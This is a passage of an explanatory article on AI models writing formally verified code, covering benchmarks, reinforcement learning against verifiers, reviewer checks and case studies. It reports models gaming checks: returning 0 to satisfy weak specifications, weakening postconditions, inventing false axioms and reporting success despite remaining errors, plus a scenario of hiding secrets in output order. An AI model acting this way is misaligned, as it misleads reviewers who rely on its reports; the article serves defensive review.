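The mix of tasks differs between the languages, but the gap remains on the 172 tasks that exist in all three, where at least one model solved 96% in Dafny, 78% in Verus and 44% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons. Dafny's whole numbers have no size limit, whereas Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size numbers, so the model must also prove that nothing overflows. Verus is also newer than Dafny, and models have seen less of it in training. In Lean, the model has to supply much more of the proof, and models had mostly learned Lean from mathematics rather than programs. A person writing a Lean proof also sees what remains to be proved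 after every step, while the models received that information at most five times per task.

The Lean figure also depends on the choice of tasks. About a quarter of the Lean tasks used a feature so new that it barely appeared in models' training data, and at least one model solved only 7.6% of those tasks. Without those tasks, the Lean figure would be about 33%.

Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether it would help to add a prose description to the specifications from VERINA, a collection of 189 small programming tasks originally written in Lean. This produced no statistically significant improvement. The share of tasks solved by at least one model went from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. The descriptions may not have helped because the specifications already stated what the program must do, and a description of the task rarely helps with the proof.

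Some of the successful programs were proved against specifications that did not capture the intended task. The researchers inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source, or roughly 120 in all. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original, mostly in Verus. The sample is small, but it suggests that in about a quarter of the successes the model had proved its program correct against the wrong specification. The researchers found no cheating in these successes beyond what their screen already caught.

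DafnyBench measures a narrower skill. In each of its 782 tasks, the model receives a Dafny program and its specification, with the loop invariants and assertions removed, and must restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the program. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68%. Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test with the original prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 89%. Their abstract reports a rise from 68% to 96%, but the 96% counts every task that at least one model solved, so it isn't comparable with a single model's score.

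### Why the proof fails more often than the program

In May 2026, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues measured the gap between programs and proofs more directly in *VeriContest*. They collected 1,006 problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a prose description, an expert-reviewed Verus specification, a correct Rust program and a proof. They gave ten models some of these parts and asked for the others. The table shows how often two of the models succeeded on a single attempt.

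| What the model wrote | What it received | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Prose | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Program | Specification | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| Specification | Prose | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| Proof | Specification and program | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| All three | Prose | 6.8% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the ten models at both writing programs from prose and writing proofs, but it was seven times more likely to succeed at the program. One reason is that the proofs are longer. The median program has 33 lines and the median proof 94, with 12 loop invariants and 17 assertions. The longest proof has 1,769 lines. Another reason is that a proof has to establish why the program is correct. A test only compares the program's output with the known answer, but a verifier rejects a correct program if one necessary invariant is missing.

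A proof can be much longer than the code it verifies, as with a program that reverses the digits of a number. The main loop moves the last digit of one number to the end of another, so 123 and 0 become 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, and finally 0 and 321. The invariant is that continuing from the current pair always leads to the expected answer, 321. The loop takes a few lines of Rust, but in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 150 lines of Lean to prove the program correct, including its handling of negative numbers and of results too large for 32 bits.

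Training data probably contributes too, since it contains a huge number of programs but few formal specifications or proofs. All ten models in the study by Xie and colleagues wrote fewer correct programs when they received the specification instead of the prose. GPT-5.5 dropped from 97.5% to 77.4%, and scored 84.5% when it received both. A common mistake was to copy Verus types that exist only for proofs, such as the unbounded integer "int", into code that has to run.

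That seems to conflict with the vericoding benchmark, where prose didn't help. But Xie and colleagues judged only whether the program passed the tests, while Bursuc and colleagues also required a proof. If most failures come from the proof, prose that helps the model write the program will hardly change the score. It seems sensible to give the model the prose along with the formal specification, since the verifier will still check the program against the specification alone.

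Error messages help much more than extra attempts. On a sample of 200 problems, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 either ten independent attempts at each proof or up to ten rounds of repair, in which it received its last failed proof and the errors from Verus. It proved 20.5% of the programs correct with independent attempts and 48.5% with repair.

### Scores in late 2026

The models tested in the vericoding benchmark are now more than a year old, and newer ones do far better. Serbanuta and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved every program correct in a 1,007-problem version of VeriContest in October 2026. They work for Asymptotic, a company that verifies customers' code with the tool they tested, so this is a vendor's result. The tool translates the Rust program and its specification into Lean, and the model writes a Lean proof. The problems produced 1,325 theorems. The median proof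 took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check.

This result isn't directly comparable with the 13.8% for GPT-5.5, because Opus 5.5 was newer, could run Lean without limit while working, and could submit up to 40 versions of each proof, though no proof needed more than seven. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 of them on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Even the first-attempt rate of 36% is well above the earlier scores. However, the Verus proofs had been public since May and may have been in the model's training data, whereas the Lean proofs didn't exist before this experiment.

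Specifications can also be mistranslated. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate all 1,007 of the vericoding benchmark's specifications in their own tool's format. Tests confirmed 658 of the translations, and an AI agent reviewed another 211 and found none wrong or weakened. The remaining 138 belonged to groups from which the agent reviewed only a sample.

Anthropic's small models have improved too. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it tried. Its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, proved eight at its lowest effort setting and all ten at every higher setting.

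Results on VERINA have risen in the same way, and the tasks are now too easy to distinguish the best systems. In 2025 the best model in the benchmark's original study proved only 4.9% of the programs correct on one attempt. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon Web Services, report in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that their system resolved all 189 tasks. The system uses a commercial model, Claude Fable 5, without further training. An agent can give parts of a proof to other agents, which work separately and return only their findings. The hardest proofs used more than 300 of these agents. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test the same model without this arrangement, so it isn't known how much the arrangement contributed to the result.

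A task counts as "resolved" if the system either proves that the given program meets its specification or proves that it doesn't. The second outcome means the benchmark's own program and specification disagree. Harmonic, a company that sells a proof-writing system, reported in 2025 that it had resolved 183 of the VERINA tasks, with 160 proofs and therefore 23 refutations. Logical Intelligence, another vendor, reported a score of 100% in 2026.

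Ganguly and colleagues resolved 113 tasks from CLEVER, the HumanEval problems with specifications in Lean, or 79% of the 143 that worked with their version of Lean. They also made a harder collection by having a model write Rust programs for LeetCode problems, translating these into Lean, and having a model write specifications for them. Because the programs use fixed-size numbers and change data in place, a proof must show that no sum overflows and that no command reads past the end of a list. The system proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements, or 52.7%, with 30 minutes allowed for each. It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of the full contracts. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since a model wrote them.

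In all these results, the model received a finished program and wrote only the proof. In vericoding, it must also write the program. *P³* (2026) tested this on VERINA in August, with agents that could use Lean as they worked. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8% of the tasks, and 74.6% when it had to plan the program and proof together. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 59.3% to 72.0% with the same method. In the vericoding benchmark a year earlier, the best single model had solved 15.3% of these tasks in Lean, though with only five attempts and no tools.

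Planning the program and proof together may help because some correct programs are much easier to prove than others. For the doorman's list, the slow program that counts each number separately closely matches the specification, so its proof is short. The proof of the fast program, which counts everything in a single pass, needs an invariant about the table of counts. So a model that only has to satisfy the checker will tend to write the slow program, unless the specification limits the running time.

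Most of these tasks are still single functions whose specifications somebody else has already written. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their result carries over to customers' code, where they must write the specifications from scratch. Some researchers have begun to test agents on larger software. *Vero* (2026) requires agents to write the code and proofs for whole repositories, and counts a repository as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it. Easy specifications could inflate a partial score, and the code may violate a specification that the agent leaves unproved.

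### Training a model against the verifier

Developers can also use a verifier to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes attempts like the better ones more likely. If the reward comes from tests, the model may learn to exploit gaps in the tests. A proof leaves no untested inputs to exploit, and a computer can check it without a human grader.

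Tan trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified the program, 0.1 if the program only compiled, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that changed the contract or switched off the verifier also received 0.

The model made eight attempts at each task, and the training procedure compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

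Suppose two of the eight attempts receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others has about −0.58. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the others less likely. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

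If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and we ignore the partial reward, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. This is over 99% when p is one half but only about 8% when p is one in a hundred. The model therefore learns mainly from tasks it sometimes solves, and early in training these are the easy ones.

On problems that Tan had kept out of the training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But when he read some of the programs, he found that the model had met some specifications without working out a solution. One task was about packing cowbells into boxes, and its only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The model's program returned 0 for every input. In another task, the specification contained a function that computed the remaining area of a farm, and the model's program called it. That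 program was at least correct, but the model had learned nothing about solving the problem.

A weak specification can let a wrong program through, and in training it also affects how the model handles other tasks. "Return 0" is short and easy to produce by chance, so under a weak specification the model is soon rewarded for it, while a proper solution to a harder task may never appear among the eight attempts. The outputs that Tan examined became shorter during training and settled into repeated patterns. The check against altered contracts didn't prevent this, because the model could satisfy such weak contracts without altering them.

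Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks that had passed the benchmark's quality checks, and kept the 1,149 it judged reasonably faithful to the original problem and not trivial. With these tasks, the average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The reward was now a better measure of whether the model had solved the original problem, but the model solved the tasks so rarely that it had much less to learn from.

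In a further experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. Training raised the share of held-out tasks it solved from 5.4% to 31.1%. In his abstract, Tan compares the 31.1% with the 9.7% from the previous run, but he cautions that the model, the reward and the number of attempts had all changed. The model also learned little about using the error messages. Of 90 successes in the logs from held-out tasks, 87 came on the first attempt. In more than half of the training runs that began with a failure, the model later replaced its program with an empty or nearly empty one.

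## Deciding whether to accept a program that has passed

When a model returns a program with a proof, the reviewer may see only a line from the checker such as "5 verified, 0 errors". Tan's cowbell program, which returned 0 for every input, also passed its check. The reviewer needs to know which specification the checker used, what it assumed without proof, and whether the program it checked is the one that will run. The reviewer can find this out without reading the proof, and many of the checks take only minutes.

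### Compare the specification with the agreed copy

The reviewer should keep the agreed specification where the model can't edit it, and compare the submitted one with it. Bursuc and colleagues screened for models that replaced a postcondition with "true". They also checked for models that commented out the specification, though no model tried this. A model that fills two gaps in a file can do it by opening a comment in the first gap and closing it in the second. The text of the specification between them is unchanged, but the checker skips it. The reviewer should therefore also have the checker print the statement it has proved.

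The comparison must include every definition that the specification uses. For example, the binary addition specification uses the helper function str2int. If a model changed str2int to return 0 for every list, the postcondition would read the same but would only require that 0 = 0 + 0.

A theorem can also cover less than its name suggests. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes proofs about Plonky3, a cryptography toolkit written in Rust. One Plonky3 function decides how far a calculation should advance in the next round, and a theorem is meant to guarantee that the calculation never overshoots the final target. The function takes an optional input, but the theorem covers only calls that omit it. Judging by the code, the guarantee holds for the other calls too.

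Comparing texts doesn't help when people disagree about what the specification should have been. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, people ran the Lean proof through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. But mathematicians were still arguing about whether the proof answered the original question.

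### Look for steps that nobody proved

Lean accepts a file that has "sorry" in place of a proof, with a warning, so that people can write a long proof in stages. Klaus and colleagues stated six theorems about the Plonky3 function, and four still had "sorry" when the paper appeared. They disclose this in the text, but a table in the same paper lists six theorems under "What was proved". In Dafny, an author can write "assume" before a claim, or state a helper theorem without proving it. The command `dafny audit` lists these assumptions.

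A tool may also report success without having checked anything. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found this problem in IronFleet, one of three systems it examined in which several computers keep copies of the same data. IronFleet's build tool read Dafny's output only as far as the error count. If the solver crashed, the count was still zero, and Dafny reported the crash on a later line, which the build tool did not read. The build tool then accepted any program, even one containing the claim that "false" was true. A solver can crash just because the machine has run out of memory.

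Reviewers can catch many faults that make a verification tool accept incorrect programs by also submitting a program with an absurd claim, such as 0 = 1. If the tool accepts that claim, its acceptance of the real program can't be trusted. A crash may affect only one of the two runs, so reviewers should also search the full output for errors.

### Check that something satisfies the preconditions

A reviewer can rule out an impossible precondition, such as the one that required a[0] < a[0], by asking for an ordinary input and a proof that it satisfies all the preconditions together. *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits* reports on a contest for proofs about cryptographic programs. The winning team apparently made the "if" part of each "if p, then q" claim false, which makes the claim true whatever q is, though the report's writer wasn't sure that this was exactly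 what happened.

A precondition can also be possible in theory but false where the program runs. The proof of Chapar, another system in the study by Fonseca and colleagues, relied on the network delivering messages reliably, but Chapar's servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could replace a new value with an old one, and one lost message could prevent a server from ever showing later updates. So the reviewer should list the proof's assumptions about the program's environment and find out who or what guarantees each one.

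Chapar also included a check that could never fail. In an example program, one user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". If another user sees that post, the photo should be there too. The check should have confirmed that the photo wasn't empty, but it tested the post, which the program had just found not to be empty.

A reviewer can find empty checks and missing conditions by breaking the program on purpose and running the verifier again. IronFleet's server recognized repeated requests, so a request that arrived twice took effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. The developers replied that they had known the specification didn't cover repeated requests, and that the application using their library could handle them. That may be reasonable, but someone building a payment system on the library would need to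 know that the specification doesn't cover them.

### Compare the axioms with an approved list

An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs use a few standard ones. For example, propext treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. But a model could also declare "onlyOnce is correct" as an axiom and then prove the theorem in one line. This Lean command reveals it:

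```
#print axioms onlyOnce_correct
```

The command lists every axiom behind the theorem, including those the proof uses through other theorems. A leftover "sorry" appears as sorryAx. For an ordinary program, the approved list can usually be just the three standard axioms, propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the separate checker nanoda lets its user choose which axioms to allow.

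Models sometimes add an axiom without meaning to cheat. In a reply to a post by regehr (2026), the user dpiponi described asking OpenAI's Codex to prove a standard theorem, which involved going through many cases. Codex used native_decide, a command that settles a claim by running compiled code. This is much faster than having the kernel work through the cases, but it meant dpiponi had to trust both the kernel and the software that runs Lean programs. Lean records the use of native_decide as an extra axiom, so the command above would reveal it.

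That other software is much larger than the kernel, and it has bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean displayed with check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in a test version of 4.34.0.

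### Run a second, independent checker

Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that they did this because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. In July 2026, two of these versions accepted a false proof.

The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old copy of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in Rust, also accepted it.

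On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. According to de Moura's postmortem, which the forum user skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the first fix came one hour after the report. The developers released the repaired version, 4.32.2, the same day.

According to the postmortem, Lean's kernel lacked a check. When it processed one unusual kind of data type, it dropped part of the definition without examining it. Lean normally checks that part before anything reaches the kernel, so an author could exploit the bug only with a program that sends definitions to the kernel directly. Nanoda did examine that part but lacked an unrelated check. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and the latest version had already fixed it. The "disproof" passed both checkers because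 Lean's kernel skipped an expression that the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

How much this should lower confidence in checkers depends on who or what writes the proofs. An honest mistake is very unlikely to produce this combination, so a kernel is still far better than a human reader at catching ordinary errors. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* gives the problem a medium severity score of 6.8 out of 10.

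A model that tries thousands of approaches until something passes is a greater danger, because it can find a proof that exploits a gap in each checker even if the two rarely miss the same accidental error. Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura as writing of such cases, "This is going to keep happening." Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

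People also found the Collatz error quickly because a claimed disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts, who would be unlikely to examine a false proof that a mailing-list program removes duplicates.

A second checker is still worth running, since the false proof needed two different bugs, and the current version of nanoda doesn't have the one the proof used. But a second checker helps only if its code is really independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the kernel's design. In the release notes for the repaired version, Lean (2026) recommends that anyone who may receive malicious proofs update nanoda as well as Lean. Reviewers should also keep the proofs they have accepted and recheck them after each kernel repair, which takes only computer time.

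Lean's developers also recommend a tool called comparator for checking possibly dishonest proofs. It would have blocked the bug that Hulin found, because that bug can be exploited only if the author's program runs in the same process as the kernel, but it would not have stopped the Collatz proof. Lean's notes on a later release confirm that comparator misses some of the kernel bugs unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

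Mathematicians have since used these checks on a proof far too long for anyone to read. According to News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* (2026), the Lean community reported in November 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, had passed Lean's kernel and independent checkers. The community had also compared the theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis.

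The SMT solvers that Dafny and Verus use have bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver, could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. If the verifier supports more than one solver, the reviewer can rerun the proof with a different one.

### Make sure the proved code is the code that runs

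Many proofs are about a translation of the program, so they don't cover inputs on which the original behaves differently. Hax, a tool from the company Cryspen, translates Rust into Lean and other languages. Klaus and colleagues cite *The Verification Facade*, a 2026 analysis by Symbolic Software, which found that for some kinds of Rust code the translation doesn't behave like the original. They therefore used Hax only on simple functions with bounded loops, where they consider it reliable.

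Some production code was too complicated for the tools to translate. For that code, Klaus and colleagues rewrote the mathematical core as a simpler program and proved that program correct. They describe it as equivalent to the original but don't report a proof of this. A reviewer can at least run both programs on many generated inputs and compare the results.

The same problem affects FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with outside researchers to prove that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. It exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the team doesn't promise that the three agree, and somebody has to check the Lean statements by hand. The two programs for checking replies, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++, agreed on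 every test. This is useful evidence but doesn't prove that they always will.

The author can also create a mismatch deliberately. Lean lets a programmer attach separate, usually faster code to a function. The proof is about the original definition, but the compiled program runs the attached code. The reviewer should search for these attachments and either remove them or add them to the trusted base. The team should then build the program from the exact files the checker read, on a machine the author doesn't control.

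### Test the whole system

Even when all these checks succeed, the proved code has to work with a network, a disk and other programs. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Chapar and a third system, Verdi, and found 16.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server could delete its old backup before saving the new one |
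| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool treated a solver crash as success |
| Specifications and checks | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a repeated request to take effect twice |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or stop responding. Only one of the 11 involved code generated from a proved program. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory while listing the missed requests. The proof guaranteed that the list would be correct but didn't cover memory use, which most postconditions also leave out.

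The protocols are the rules by which the servers agree on their data, and they are hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues also found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four ordinary systems of this kind. They caution against comparing totals, since the ordinary systems were much larger and had many users. Still, their long search found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which suggests that the proofs prevented them.

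An earlier experiment found much the same thing in CompCert, the C compiler with a full proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool called Csmith that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

Researchers found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the part that reads the C program, which had no proof. One affected a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled function returned false. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the rule that a certain number must fit in 16 bits, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, which is below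 the minimum of −32,768. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

Researchers who used Csmith to test C compilers found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage, which had been proved correct, even after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in this stage, which rewrites programs to run faster. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. *Trust, But Verify*, a post by Regehr, one of the researchers, still argues for testing proved code by independent means. A reply to the post adds that Csmith is useful for checking CompCert's formal description of C, which is part of the trusted base.

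People wrote all those programs, but tests have also found a fault in software used by a proved program that AI wrote. In 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a data compression program, and proved it correct. A post on kirancodes.me describes the project and an attempt to break it. The attempt found a heap overflow, in which a program goes past the end of the memory reserved for it. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the fault was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs, not in the kernel. The program could therefore crash or expose its users to attack even if the proof was valid.

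These cases suggest where to test first. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and simulates operating system errors. It also checks the specifications and tools, and in total it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### What an untrusted author can still do

A program that passes all these checks can still do anything the specification doesn't mention. Suppose a charity asks a model for a program that removes duplicates from its mailing list. The specification requires the program to keep the first copy of every address, in the original order, and says nothing about the network. A careless author might add an error-reporting service that sends the addresses to another company whenever something goes wrong. A hostile author might send out the whole list, but only in December, so that tests in June wouldn't reveal it.

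An author can hide a message in a correct answer if the specification leaves a choice open. If the addresses may come back in any order, eight of them can be arranged in 40,320 ways, enough to encode any four-digit PIN the program can access. Anyone who knows the encoding can then read the PIN from the published list. Specifying the order prevents this.

One remedy is for the specification to state what must not change, for example by requiring that the program send no messages and change no files except the one containing the result. Listing what the program may do and forbidding everything else is safer than listing forbidden actions, because a writer who bans network messages may forget about a folder that another program uploads every night. But the verifier can enforce such a rule only for things that its model of the machine includes. In Dafny, for example, network access normally goes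 through code written in another language, and Dafny assumes that this code satisfies its contract.

The other remedy is to restrict the program's environment. The charity can run the program without a network connection and let it read only one file and write only one other. The operating system enforces these limits independently of the specification, so they apply even to actions that nobody anticipated. However, the code that enforces them becomes part of the trusted base, and a bug in it could let the program bypass the limits.

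Restrictions are also less useful when the program needs the access that makes it dangerous. If it must email a newsletter as well as tidy the address list, it needs a connection to the mail server, which it could also use to send the list to a stranger. The charity could instead have the program write its messages to a file. A second program, written by a different author and short enough for somebody to read, would then send only messages with the approved text, and only to addresses on the list. It should also sort the messages before sending them, because the untrusted program could otherwise encode a secret in their order.

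## What the method has cost and achieved on real software

Before language models could write proofs, experts needed years to verify a real system. The best-known example is seL4, the central part of an operating system, which controls how other programs use the memory and the processor. In 2009, its developers estimated that proving it correct had taken about 20 person-years, including about nine spent on reusable tools and libraries. They verified 8,700 lines of C, or about two lines per person per working day. The proof was roughly 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C.

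Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives twenty years for seL4 and six for the compiler CompCert. These are best read as person-years, since several people worked on seL4 at once. Brun and colleagues count only about 2.4 lines of proof per line of code for CompCert. Its developers wrote most of the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, so they didn't have to reason about C pointers.

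*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. That is much less than six years, but the agents started with a finished compiler, a finished specification and a working proof. Most recent figures also depend heavily on what the model received at the start, and in most of these projects people had written the program long before.

### A proof in half a day

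Three people spent five months proving the correctness of curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptographic library used in the messaging app Signal. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model wrote a new proof in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99.

The library calculates with numbers of up to 255 bits. These are too long for a processor to handle in one piece, so the library stores each number in several parts. The following contract for addition is adapted from an illustration by Sun and colleagues:

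as_nat(field_add(a, b)) = (as_nat(a) + as_nat(b)) mod P

The function as_nat converts the parts into a whole number, and "mod P" means the remainder after division by P, which for this library is the prime 2^255 − 19. The contract doesn't mention the parts or how digits carry from one to the next, which is where a programmer is most likely to make a mistake.

People wrote the Rust code and the outer contracts, which cover the functions that other programs call. They also supplied a library of basic facts, including 48 axioms. The model, Claude Fable 5, wrote all the proofs and the internal contracts that connect the code to the outer contracts. An easy internal contract could not weaken the overall claim, because Verus still had to derive the fixed outer contracts from the internal ones.

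Sun and colleagues built a control program that gave the model one part of the library at a time and checked its work by script. They also tried an older model and ran Fable 5 without the control program.

| Run | Time | Recorded cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 with the control program | 11.4 hours | $467 | Complete proof |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with the control program | 62.3 hours | $857 | Complete proof |
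| Claude Fable 5 alone | 7.4 hours | $1,117 | Reported success, but seven errors remained |

Problems with an early version of the system prompted the scripts. That version had an easier task, because people had supplied the internal contracts too. After 52 hours and $1,452, it reported success on 97.1% of the conditions. A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the model had invented, and ten of those axioms were false. One stated that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. This implies that two different strings are equal, since both equal the compressed form of the same point, and anything can be proved from that contradiction.

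The model's instructions had forbidden both new axioms and changes to the specification, but a script enforced only the second rule. The specification stayed intact through all 451 rounds of work. In a fresh session, the model proved corrected versions of all 11 claims for $45, so it was capable of doing the job honestly. The later system therefore uses scripts to enforce eight rules, including bans on adding axioms and on looking up the old proof in the project's history.

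Sun and colleagues say that the 11.4 hours and the five months aren't directly comparable. Five months is calendar time, and nobody measured the hours worked. The 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent writing the contracts, dividing the library into tasks and choosing the order in which the model should prove them. The researchers had also tuned their system on the same library. They still expect a large reduction in human effort, which seems likely, but they haven't measured it.

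The existing proof was public, so the model could have seen it in training. But the model's proof was less than half as long, and 108 of its 196 proof functions had no counterpart in the existing proof, so the model can't simply have reproduced that proof from memory.

After people had written a formal version of the published standard, Claude Opus 4.8 also verified the portable version of chacha20, an encryption program, in 15 minutes for $4.14. Nobody had verified that version before. Two of the researchers, Sun and Clark Barrett, also list an affiliation with &Truth, a company that Barrett co-founded to build AI systems for this kind of work, according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*. They therefore have a commercial interest in the result.

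### Specifications copied from a standard

Cryptography suits formal specification unusually well, because standards bodies publish exact descriptions of what each algorithm must compute. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, used such standards to verify parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They transcribed each standard into Lean as literally as possible, ideally line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two. Agents helped with the transcription and people reviewed it. The researchers also ran the Lean version on the official test cases and proved properties that the standards mention, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

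One of their examples, simplified from an encryption algorithm called ML-KEM, computes the remainder of x after division by 3,329. Division is slow on most processors, so the program multiplies by 2^32 / 3,329, rounded up to 1,290,168, and discards the last 32 bits:

```
quotient := (x × 1,290,168) / 2^32, rounded down
x := x − quotient × 3,329
```

If x is 5,000, the product is 6,450,840,000, which is about 1.5 times 2^32. The quotient rounds down to 1, and x becomes 1,671, the correct remainder. The precondition is that x is less than 2 × 3,329. The postcondition is that the new x is the remainder when the old x is divided by 3,329. Lean also requires a proof that no step overflows or goes below zero.

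The precondition is necessary because the multiplier is slightly too large. The shortcut first fails at x = 2,173,836, where the quotient comes out as 653 instead of 652 and the subtraction gives −1. Testing every number up to two million would not reveal this error. The contract requires a proof that x is below 6,658 wherever a verified program calls the function.

The whole project has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 to 1. A ratio like this used to indicate the amount of human labour, but agents now write nearly all the proofs. Microsoft's researchers first spent about six months verifying one layer of ML-KEM. They now need about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review to formalize, write and verify another algorithm. They don't attribute the whole gain to AI, because they also improved their other tools over the same period.

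In that process, the agent may write the program too. Ho and colleagues present the new algorithms as experimental, though, and don't claim they are ready for production. The deployed code they verified, such as SHA-3 and ML-KEM, had come from C, and they found minor flaws in that code.

The proofs also have to be updated when the code changes, which used to be one of the main objections to them. Rewriting a loop for speed may invalidate its invariant and every proof that relies on it. Ho and colleagues report that agents do much of this repair work. The proofs still depend on the correctness of the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, and axioms about special processor instructions that people transcribed from the manufacturers' manuals. The theorems also don't cover timing. An attacker who measures how long a program takes can sometimes work out a secret key, even if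 every result is correct, so SymCrypt's developers test the compiled code separately for such leaks.

### Signal's encryption

The contracts for curve25519-dalek and SymCrypt require correct arithmetic, but a message's secrecy also depends on how an app combines the calculations, which keys it stores and when it deletes them. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had proved secrecy properties of the code behind Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol.

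Signal changes its keys constantly. If a thief copies the keys from a phone, he should still be unable to read earlier messages, because old keys can't be recovered from newer ones. Once the two phones have exchanged fresh secrets, he should also be unable to read new messages, unless he still has access to the phone. A specification of these properties has to describe what an attacker can see and do, as well as what the program computes.

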